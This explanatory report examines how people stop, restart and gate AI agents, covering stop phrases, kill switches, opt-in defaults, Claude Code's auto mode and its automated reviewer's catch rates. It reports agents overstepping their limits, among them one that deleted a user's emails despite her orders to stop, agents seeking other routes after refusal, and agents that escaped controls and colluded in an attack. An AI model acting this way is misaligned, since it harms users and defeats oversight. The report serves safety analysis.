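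Yue knew the agent was acting because she could see its commands on her phone. But her messages had no effect, and the control that did work was on a computer elsewhere. It is less clear whether she could undo the damage. One command referred to moving emails to the trash, which mail services usually let people reverse for a while.

Yue's messages probably failed because OpenClaw passed them to the model as ordinary conversation. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* lists the exact phrases that abort a run, each of which the user has to send as a separate message. By default, any other message sent during a run only steers it, reaching the model at its next step. All three of Yue's orders to stop are now on the list, but at least two seem to have been added after she sent them, because OpenClaw (2026) announced "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" as new stop phrases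 in the notes for test version 2026.2.24.

The longer list would have helped Yue, but the next person may use different words. The software still requires an exact match, so "Stop deleting my emails!" would presumably only steer the agent rather than stop it. A stop button in the chat would be safer because the user wouldn't need to remember a phrase. OpenClaw also advises users to end a background process the agent has started by asking the agent to run a "kill" command, which is little help if the agent has stopped following instructions.

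A better stop control would have limited the damage, but a permission rule could have prevented it. Yue's request that the agent ask for approval existed only as text in the conversation. A rule that the program enforces, like those in Anthropic's Claude Code, would have survived compaction.

### How common are documented stop controls?

Cursor, which makes a coding agent, lets people step in remotely by sharing the agent's screen. Its guide, *Computer use and desktop sharing*, covers agents on machines that the customer runs. On Linux, authorised viewers can watch the agent's desktop and, unless the customer chooses view-only, take over its mouse and keyboard. The shared desktop is separate from the machine's own, so viewers don't see anyone else's work. Viewers learn far more from a live picture than from a notification. But taking over the mouse doesn't necessarily stop the agent, and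 the guide doesn't explain whether the agent pauses or mention a stop key. On a Mac, the agent uses the desktop of whoever is signed in, and sharing isn't available.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of them. Four others act autonomously but have no documented stop option: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, the only options are to stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment.

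Users have particularly little chance to interrupt browser agents. Staufer and colleagues report that after sending a request to Perplexity's Comet or Browser Use's agent, a user can't easily intervene until the agent finishes. Any damage may also be hard to trace, since only ten of the 30 products provide detailed records of the agent's actions.

These counts are based only on documentation. The AI Agent Index used public information as of 31 December 2025 and didn't test the agents, according to its *Further Details*. Some products may have added a stop control since then, and others may have one that nobody documented. A documented control can also fail when someone needs it.

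### When nobody is at the keyboard

A user who is away from the computer can't press Esc to stop an agent. With Anthropic's Dispatch, a user can send a task from a phone and start a Claude Code session that controls the desktop at home, if the user has enabled desktop control. The phone receives an alert when the session finishes or needs approval. If the agent makes a mistake in an application the user has already approved, it may not need further approval, so the first alert may come only after the session has finished.

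Anthropic limits this risk by making application approvals in Dispatch sessions expire after 30 minutes instead of lasting the whole session. The expiry cuts off the agent's access even if nobody notices a problem, although an agent can still delete many emails in half an hour.

A scheduled agent may start when its owner has forgotten about it. In February 2026, Willison quoted Anthropic's explanation that Cowork skips a scheduled task if the computer is asleep or the application is closed, then runs it automatically when the computer wakes or the application opens. Someone who opens a laptop to give a presentation could therefore start a task that was scheduled for the night before.

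The schedule should therefore have limits. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, has a command that repeats a task at intervals. The *Slash Commands Reference* describes options to cap the number of runs or have a separate model end the repetition when a condition is met. The cap is more dependable, because the model may misjudge the condition. Users can also pause, resume or stop the repetition. If someone halts Monday's run because it is deleting the wrong files, the stop control should also hold Tuesday's run until they have found out why, since the agent could otherwise repeat the mistake.

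**Cloud machines.** Yue could end the run by going to the computer. That doesn't work for Claude Code's cloud sessions, which continue after the user closes the application or shuts down their computer. The user has to reach the session through a website or phone app instead. If that fails, the owner of an account the agent is using can try to cancel the agent's login, which cuts off its access even though it is still running.

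Stopping an agent may not stop the secondary agents it started. Claude's desktop application lists the commands and secondary agents running in the background of a session, and the user can stop each one separately. This is useful when only one has gone wrong, but it is slow if the user has to stop ten. A product that runs many agents therefore needs both a way to stop one and a way to stop them all.

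Agents can also pass work to each other. Claude can send messages between sessions in the desktop application, but Anthropic blocks messages to or from any session that nobody is watching. A mistake in an unattended session therefore can't spread to the user's other sessions through these messages.

### Should an agent wait for an absent user?

An agent that needs approval while its user is away can either wait or treat the silence as a refusal, because going ahead would make the approval requirement meaningless.

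Waiting for approval keeps the decision with the user, but the agent can sit idle all night if its request comes five minutes after they leave. By morning, the page may have changed or someone else may have edited the document, so the user would be approving an action planned for a different situation. In Claude Code, a waiting session may hold the screen lock and keep other sessions from using the desktop.

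Refusing lets the agent continue with work that doesn't need approval. Claude Code does this through its `denyInsteadOfPrompting` setting. A repository can't turn this setting on, which is sensible because the repository's author doesn't know whether anyone is at the computer. The command-line version also has a permission mode, `dontAsk`, that refuses actions for which a rule requires approval.

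After a refusal, however, an agent may look for another way to do the same thing, as some did in the cases described earlier. Refusal is therefore safest when firm limits also block the other routes. It suits a nightly job of many separate tasks, where the agent can skip one and list it for the morning. Waiting is better when everything else depends on the answer, as long as the agent checks the screen again before it acts.

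### Who should be able to restart the agent?

The user, the employer and the vendor can each stop an agent, but they have different powers and know different things:

| Who stops it | What they can halt | What they may not know |
|---|---|---|
| The user | One run, or all the runs they can reach | Whether the same fault is affecting other people |
| The employer | Agents on company machines and accounts | What each task was for and how far it had got |
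| The vendor | Access to the model, for one customer or for everyone | What a sudden halt will leave half-finished |

The vendor has the broadest power to stop an agent. An agent can't choose its next action without the model, so cutting off the model ends the loop, although commands already running may continue. But Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that no single button can shut off AI, because powerful systems run across many computers. Companies are therefore combining methods to detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and shut down the resources they need. OpenAI overhauled its response system after the Hugging Face incident, in which agents escaped their intended controls and worked together in an attack.

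Restarting an agent should require the consent of everyone whose stop is still in force. If the user and the employer have both stopped it, neither should be able to restart it alone. The agent should never be able to lift a stop, and no stop should lift automatically on a schedule.

After a user stops an agent, that user should normally decide whether it resumes, because they saw what went wrong. An employer may still need the work finished, for example if the employee has gone on holiday halfway through moving a customer database. The employer could then assign the task to another person, who would read the record of what the agent did and start a new session. Resuming the old session would risk repeating the mistake that led the employee to stop it.

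If the employer stops an agent, employees shouldn't be able to restart it, since the employer may be responding to an attack that employees can't see. Once the employer lifts the stop, employees should choose which of their own tasks the agent resumes. Otherwise, an agent that was stopped after paying an invoice but before recording the payment might pay it again.

The same applies after a vendor shuts off its service. The vendor is best placed to know whether it has fixed the fault, so it should decide when the service returns, and customers should decide whether to resume their own runs. But a vendor loses money while the service is off, so if its agents have harmed people outside the company, an independent investigator should also have to agree before they run again.

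## Should control be off until the user turns it on?

An agent that never gets desktop access doesn't need a stop button there. The vendor chooses the default, and so decides whether the agent gets that access for people who never open the settings.

"Off by default" can describe three separate settings: the feature switch, the permission mode a session starts in, and how long an approval lasts. Vendors don't always treat them alike. Claude Code leaves desktop control off, but on individual plans it normally starts sessions in auto mode. VS Code leaves its browser tools on but starts sessions with manual approval.

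### Defaults in current products

| Product | Feature switch | Date | How long an approval lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, desktop control | Off until the user enables it for a project | Preview since March 2026 | One session for each application |
| Codex, desktop control | Off until the user installs a plugin | Manual of June 2026 | With "Always allow", until the user removes the application |
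| Cursor on the customer's own machines | Off until someone starts the agent program with an extra option | Undated manual | macOS permissions stay on the machine |
| VS Code, browser tools | On | July 2026 | For a shared tab, until the user stops sharing it |
| Warp, cloud agents | On with Warp's own agent software, otherwise off | Undated manual | Not specified |
| Gemini on the Mac | Unclear | November 2026 | Unclear, although the user chooses the applications |

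Products that have control on by default mostly keep the agent away from the user's own desktop and logins. In VS Code, pages the agent opens have none of the user's cookies, and when GitHub turned the tools on, it kept sharing the user's own tabs as a separate choice. Warp's *Computer Use for agents*, the manual for a coding tool, describes a cloud machine that can't reach the user's computer. The main remaining danger is the internet, so Warp suggests limiting the agent to a list of safe sites.

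Warp's default also depends on how a run begins. A cloud agent gets desktop control when a program starts it without mentioning the feature, but not when someone starts it from the Warp app, where a setting for it is off by default. Desktop control is also off when the cloud machine runs Claude Code or Codex, because neither works with Warp's tools for operating the screen.

Cursor goes furthest towards making desktop control opt-in. According to its manual, this control is "never enabled by the server", so Cursor can't turn it on remotely. The user has to request it when starting the program, and Cursor doesn't download the helper application that clicks and types until they do. The helper needs its own macOS permissions even if the user has already granted them to the terminal.

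The same feature can have different defaults for different customers. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* says that desktop control in the new version of the Claude app works for those organisations only after an owner turns it on. On individual plans, users can turn it on themselves. Anthropic's *Release notes* described the March preview as needing "no setup", which seems to conflict with the setup steps Anthropic lists for Claude Code.

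### How long should a yes last?

Approvals that never expire can slowly turn an opt-in product into one where control is mostly on. Someone who chooses "Always allow" in Codex for a different application each month will have approved a dozen by the end of the year, and may have forgotten most of them. Approvals that expire after every session avoid this, but they produce more prompts, which people read less carefully as a result.

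Apple takes a middle course with one permission, Screen Recording. Since version 15, macOS periodically prompts users to reconfirm it for programs that capture the screen directly, with an option to allow it for a month. An agent that nobody uses any more will therefore eventually lose access to the screen.

Companies can also make one approval cover many machines. Apple requires a person to approve Screen Recording and doesn't let an administrator grant it remotely. Cursor advises customers with many Macs to approve it on one and copy that machine's disk to the others. This is sensible for test machines that hold nothing private. On employees' laptops, it would mean that one administrator had agreed to screen capture for everyone.

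### How auto mode became the default

Auto mode went from a restricted trial to Claude Code's default in less than five months. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it on 24 March as a research preview for Team plans. At first, an administrator had to approve it before anyone could use it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026). Anthropic opened it to all users on 10 July and announced on 7 August that it would become the default. The change took effect on 14 August for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, as Hall confirmed that day in *PSA* (2026).

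Anthropic exempted several groups:

- Enterprise customers, and developers who pay for Claude through Anthropic's programming interface or through cloud companies such as Amazon and Google
- Team customers whose administrator had already set a default
- Users who had chosen another default themselves, although they might see a single prompt asking whether to switch
- Scripts that run Claude Code with nobody present

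Claude Code also falls back to Manual mode if the chosen model doesn't support auto mode, or if Anthropic has temporarily turned auto mode off on its servers. The first session after installation may also start in Manual mode, because the program may not yet have received its settings from Anthropic. A new user could therefore come to expect Claude Code to ask before acting, and then find that it stops asking in the next session.

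On the day of the announcement, Anthropic stopped charging these plans for the extra tokens that the automated reviewer uses, which removed one reason to switch the reviewer off.

In an update of 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default beyond coding the following week, in most Claude apps on the same three plans. Anthropic's *Cowork for Team and Enterprise plans* now describes that default for Cowork, the agent for office work, where the mode is called "Automatically approve". Administrators can keep the mode but stop new tasks from starting in it, or remove it altogether. On Enterprise plans, tasks start in it only if an administrator chooses that.

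Anthropic says the test results it published in August are specific to Claude Code. It says it used the findings to strengthen auto mode in all its products, but it gives no catch rate for office work. An agent that sends emails and edits shared documents can do harm quite different from that of a destructive shell command, so the 89 per cent figure may not apply there.

Enterprise customers have waited longer than Anthropic first planned. In August, *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that the change would reach them and the cloud platforms within about a month. In late October, Anthropic was still promising to email Enterprise administrators before the change, and the Claude Code manual still lists Manual as the starting mode for Enterprise customers. The release notes up to 12 November don't mention a change, but they don't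 mention the October rollout either, so they are poor evidence that nothing happened.

### Who counted as having chosen?

Anthropic lets users who saved Manual mode as their default keep it unless they agree to switch. It moved everyone else on the three plans to auto mode and sent them a notice. In the terminal, the notice appears once, at the top of a session.

Before August, people who liked Manual mode had no reason to save it, because they already had it. Some of the users Anthropic moved had presumably never thought about the setting, while others were content with it, and the settings files look the same for both groups. Asking everyone once would have identified the users who were content, but it would have added one more prompt.

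A user in auto mode can easily return to Manual mode by pressing Shift+Tab in the terminal, and can make that permanent with one line in the user settings. Switching to auto mode is even easier, because many prompts for shell commands now include the choice "Yes, and switch to auto mode". A tired user can pick it to get rid of the prompts without deciding who should review the agent.

The built-in default can also apply to people who have saved a preference. As described earlier, Claude Code doesn't obey a repository that asks for auto mode. But according to the manual, it then uses the built-in default instead of the mode in the user's own settings. On a Pro plan, that default is auto mode. Taken literally, a Pro user who has saved Manual mode could still start in auto mode because a repository asked for it. When auto mode wasn't the built-in default, the same rule would have started the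 session in Manual mode.

### Why defaults stick

The best-known evidence on defaults concerns organ donation. *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), by Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein, compared European countries with different rules. In Germany, where people had to sign up, 12 per cent had agreed to donate, compared with 99.98 per cent in Austria, where the law assumed agreement unless a person objected.

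Germany and Austria might differ for other reasons, so Johnson and Goldstein also ran an online experiment with 161 people. Of the participants who had to opt in, 42 per cent agreed to be donors, while 82 per cent of those who had to opt out remained donors. In a third group, which had to choose with no default, 79 per cent agreed.

The result for that third group suggests that most participants were willing to donate and that the opt-in rule hid this. A vendor could learn what users of agents want in the same way, by asking them at installation whether to turn control on or off, with neither option preselected.

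Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 studies of defaults, with 73,675 participants, in *When and why defaults influence decisions* (2019). On average, a default moved choices by 0.68 standard deviations, a large effect for a small change in how a question is asked. But the results varied widely. Several studies found no significant effect, and in two, people were less likely to choose an option when it was the default. Defaults had a stronger effect when people saw them as a recommendation or as the status quo.

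A vendor that publicly describes a default as safer is recommending it. Users may reasonably follow that recommendation because Anthropic knows far more about its agent than they do, but Anthropic also benefits when agents work for longer.

Maier and colleagues (2022) later reanalysed a larger collection of studies on nudges, which are small changes in how people meet a choice. After they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the average effect fell from 0.43 standard deviations to 0.04. This is a reason to doubt the size of published averages, but it doesn't show that defaults have no effect, because the analysis also covered reminders, labels and many other nudges.

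Another criticism is that a default may change what people have formally agreed to more than what happens. Arshad and colleagues (2019) compared 35 countries and found no significant difference in the rate of donation after death between opt-in and opt-out systems. Even when someone is registered as a donor, a transplant still depends on doctors, hospitals and families. Browser control has far fewer intermediate steps. Once it is on, the model can choose to use it during any task where it seems helpful, even if the user hasn't thought about browsing.

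None of this research tested settings for AI agents, and the figures from Claude Code suggest that people often override some defaults there. While Manual mode was the default, a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. People have a strong reason to change a default that interrupts them dozens of times a day. They get no daily reminder that desktop control is off, so they probably keep that default much longer.

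### Who chooses these features, and what they gain

Opt-in rates would help show how many people want an agent to operate their computer, but good figures are hard to find. OpenAI claims more than 35 million users for its agent tools, but that figure doesn't show what share of people offered desktop control turned it on.

High use of a feature doesn't settle the question either. Anthropic staff told Willison that almost everyone at the company uses Claude Code's auto mode. But auto mode is the default there, so its use may be high partly because employees leave the setting alone.

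Anthropic's main productivity claim for auto mode is that, among Team and Enterprise customers who have adopted it, users of the mode produce about 25 per cent more pull requests (proposed code changes). These users chose auto mode, and developers who already produce more code have more to gain from an agent that doesn't stop to ask for permission, so the mode itself may not account for the whole difference.

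Suppose, for example, that auto mode has no effect on anyone's output, and that busy developers propose 12 changes a month while others propose 6. If two-thirds of auto mode's users are busy, the group averages 10 changes a month. If only one-third of the people in other modes are busy, that group averages 8. Auto mode's users then produce exactly 25 per cent more, only because more of them are busy.

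The August change offers a better test. Anthropic could measure whether output rose after 14 August among Pro, Max and Team users who had never saved a default, compared with similar developers on Enterprise plans, who stayed in Manual mode. The number of pull requests would still be a rough measure, because a developer may split the same work into smaller pieces.

In *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) adds that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. This is convenient, but it follows almost directly from removing most of the prompts, and the extra time is useful only if the agent is doing the right work.

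The customers in Vorwerck's article illustrate what people gain. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, left an agent running from 10 pm to 5 am and found three pull requests in the morning. Anthropic picked these customers, so we can't tell from them how typical such results are.

They are more informative about the limits that satisfied users keep. The same engineer reviews Claude's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. A manager at Garner Health, which made auto mode the default for all 550 employees, configured it not to approve messages to other people. An engineer at the software company Gusto goes back to checking each step when a session touches production systems. All three wanted auto mode for most of their work and a person to decide in a small part of it, which a single default can't provide.

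Hall thinks auto mode is probably the right default for experienced users, but that people should build some trust in coding agents before they rely on it. Anthropic's default doesn't depend on experience, so a beginner on a Pro plan starts in the same mode as someone with years of practice.

### The Claude Desktop complaint

In April 2026, a dispute arose over a step that came before any of these settings. After installing Claude Desktop, Anthropic's Mac application, the privacy specialist Alexander Hanff found one of its files in a folder belonging to the Brave browser. That Privacy Guy's *Anthropic silently installed a spyware bridge on my machine* sets out his evidence.

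The file is a *native messaging manifest*. It specifies which program on the computer a browser extension may start, and which extensions may start it. Claude Desktop had written identical copies for seven browsers, although only two, Chrome and Brave, were installed on the second machine that Hanff examined. The application's logs recorded 31 installations of the manifest. Hanff says that if a user deletes the file, it comes back the next time Claude Desktop runs.

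The file does nothing by itself. If a user later adds one of the three listed extensions, that extension can start Anthropic's helper program, which runs outside the browser's protections with the user's full permissions. Browser control was therefore still off, but Anthropic had completed part of the setup without asking.

The security company Malwarebytes gives a fair outside assessment in *Researcher claims Claude Desktop installs “spyware” on macOS* (2026). It doesn't think the file should be called spyware, because the file collects nothing and the technique is standard. But it agrees that the file gives attackers more to exploit, and that wanting to support many browsers doesn't excuse installing it silently.

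Some of Hanff's claims are too strong. He writes that attackers can compromise the feature about one time in four, but that figure is for attacks on the extension without its safeguards. With them, Anthropic's figure was 11.2 per cent, and both figures date from the extension's launch, well before the current models. He also argues that the installation broke the EU's ePrivacy Directive, which requires consent before a company stores information on someone's device unless this is strictly necessary for a service the person has requested. A file for a browser the user doesn't have would be hard to justify as strictly necessary, but the conclusion that the installation broke the law is a complainant's reading, not a court ruling.

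Malwarebytes asked Anthropic for a response but had not received one when it published. Some days later, That Privacy Guy's *Media coverage since the initial post* reported that Anthropic had stayed silent, and printed a letter demanding that Anthropic remove the files within 72 hours. Anthropic does not seem to have replied publicly since.

Hanff proposes modest remedies. Claude Desktop could ask at first launch whether the user wants browser control, or write the file only after the user adds the extension, and only for that browser. Cursor already works much like this, since it downloads its helper when the user first asks for desktop control. Anthropic would have had to ask users only one question, and many would probably have said yes.

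### Arguments for opt-in and for default-on

People who never use a feature gain nothing from having it on, but it can still expose them to harm. If desktop control is off, text on a malicious web page can't make the agent operate the user's mail program. An opt-in also lets the vendor explain the risk when the user wants the feature and has a reason to listen. If the vendor quietly turns the feature on by default, users may not learn about the risk until something goes wrong.

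Opting in doesn't guarantee that people understand what they agreed to. Meta said Muse's access to messages was opt-in, but Aten, the columnist who found that it had read his messages, believed he had refused. But people who do turn a feature on at least know it exists, so they are more likely to notice when the agent uses it.

The best argument for a default-on automated reviewer is that strict prompts drive people to remove all protection. Anthropic calls the old default of asking about every file change and command "purposefully conservative", and says some developers responded by switching the checks off. It also says prompts were pushing engineers at Gusto towards bypass mode until the company adopted auto mode. A slightly looser default that keeps such people out of bypass mode may leave them safer than a strict one they switch off.

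The high use of bypass mode fits this argument but doesn't prove it. Some of those sessions may have run in isolated containers, where Anthropic recommends bypass mode, and some developers would skip checks under any default. Anthropic's figures also predate the August change. A fall in bypass sessions since then would be much stronger evidence, and Anthropic could measure it.

This argument also applies only to the permission mode. People switch to bypass mode because they are tired of prompts about an agent they already use, not because desktop control was off when they installed the program. A vendor can therefore make the reviewer the default and still leave desktop control off, as Anthropic does in Claude Code.

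There are also reasons to have control on by default. Many people never explore the settings, so an opt-in feature mostly reaches enthusiasts, and people who would benefit a great deal may never learn about it. An agent that can open and check the web page it has just built is also less likely to hand over broken work. These reasons are strongest for tools like those in VS Code, where the agent's pages start without the user's logins. They are much weaker for a desktop that holds the user's mail and files. A vendor could also reach many of the same people by offering the feature when a task first needs it.

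### How good must the reviewer be?

A simple model shows how the number of users and the quality of the review trade off:

*H* = *U* × *d* × (1 − *c*) × *s*

*H* is the total harm, *U* the number of users exposed, *d* the number of dangerous actions the agent attempts per user, *c* the catch rate and *s* the average severity of an action that gets through.

Suppose that a feature is off by default and the people who turn it on review actions by hand. A quarter of sessions run in bypass mode, where nobody catches anything. In the rest, people catch 13.6 per cent of dangerous actions, as Anthropic's paid testers did. The overall catch rate is:

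*c* = 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 0.136 = 0.102

About 90 per cent of dangerous actions get through. Now suppose that the vendor turns the feature on for everyone, which multiplies the number of exposed users by five, and that an automated reviewer checks every session. Harm stays level if:

5 × (1 − *c*) = 0.898

*c* = 1 − 0.898 / 5 = 0.82

The new reviewer must catch about 82 per cent. Auto mode caught 89 per cent of the commands in Anthropic's experiment, which would be enough. The answer depends heavily on which test one believes, however. The table shows how many times the number of users could grow before total harm rose above the starting level:

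| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions missed | Growth in users before harm rises |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after Anthropic's improvements | 7% | 12.8 times |
| The 1,053 commands in Anthropic's experiment | 11% | 8.2 times |
| Anthropic's 52 real cases of overstepping | 17% | 5.3 times |
| Independent test with ambiguous tasks and an older model | 81% | 1.1 times |

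Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode for Anthropic during a two-week pilot. Anthropic then improved the reviewer, which cut its miss rate from 12 to 7 per cent. Part of that gain comes from attacks that Anthropic had seen. On a set Anthropic never saw, the improved reviewer caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the earlier version had caught.

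The calculation assumes that the new reviewer sees every session. If a quarter of sessions stay in bypass mode, even a perfect reviewer would catch only 75 per cent overall, and harm would rise after a fivefold increase in users. With a reviewer that catches 89 per cent, harm stays level only if no more than about 8 per cent of sessions remain in bypass mode. Getting people to leave bypass mode for the new default may therefore matter more than a few points of reviewer accuracy.

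If people are more careful in their own work and catch half of all dangerous actions instead of 13.6 per cent, the starting catch rate is 37.5 per cent. The reviewer then has to reach a catch rate of 87.5 per cent, which leaves almost no margin.

An agent that stops less often may run for longer and attempt more actions for each user. If the number of dangerous actions per user doubles while the number of users grows fivefold, the reviewer needs to catch 91 per cent of those actions.

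Other assumptions may make the estimate too pessimistic. People who would have left the feature off would probably use it less than those who sought it out, so five times as many users would not necessarily lead to five times as many dangerous actions.

The model also combines two decisions that a vendor can make separately. If the vendor adds the reviewer but leaves the feature off by default, the number of users doesn't change and harm falls by about 88 per cent. With auto mode's 89 per cent catch rate, turning the feature on for five times as many users then undoes more than half of that reduction. Expanding use may be worthwhile if the new users benefit enough, but a better reviewer alone doesn't justify it.

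The distribution of harm can change even when the total does not. If there are five times as many users and the same total harm, each original user faces a fifth of their previous risk. The new users, who never asked for the feature, go from no risk to that same level.

Anthropic measured the bypass share and the two catch rates in its experiment, but the fivefold increase and the constant average severity are assumptions. A third assumption in the model is that bypass sessions are no more dangerous than others, although people may use bypass mode for longer and more ambitious tasks.

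The measured catch rates come from shell commands, and nobody has published a comparable rate for desktop control, where the choice between opt-in and default-on matters most. An automated reviewer can read a command in full, but it may not know what a click will do. If auto mode caught only 60 per cent of dangerous clicks, harm would exceed its starting level once the number of users had grown about 2.2 times.
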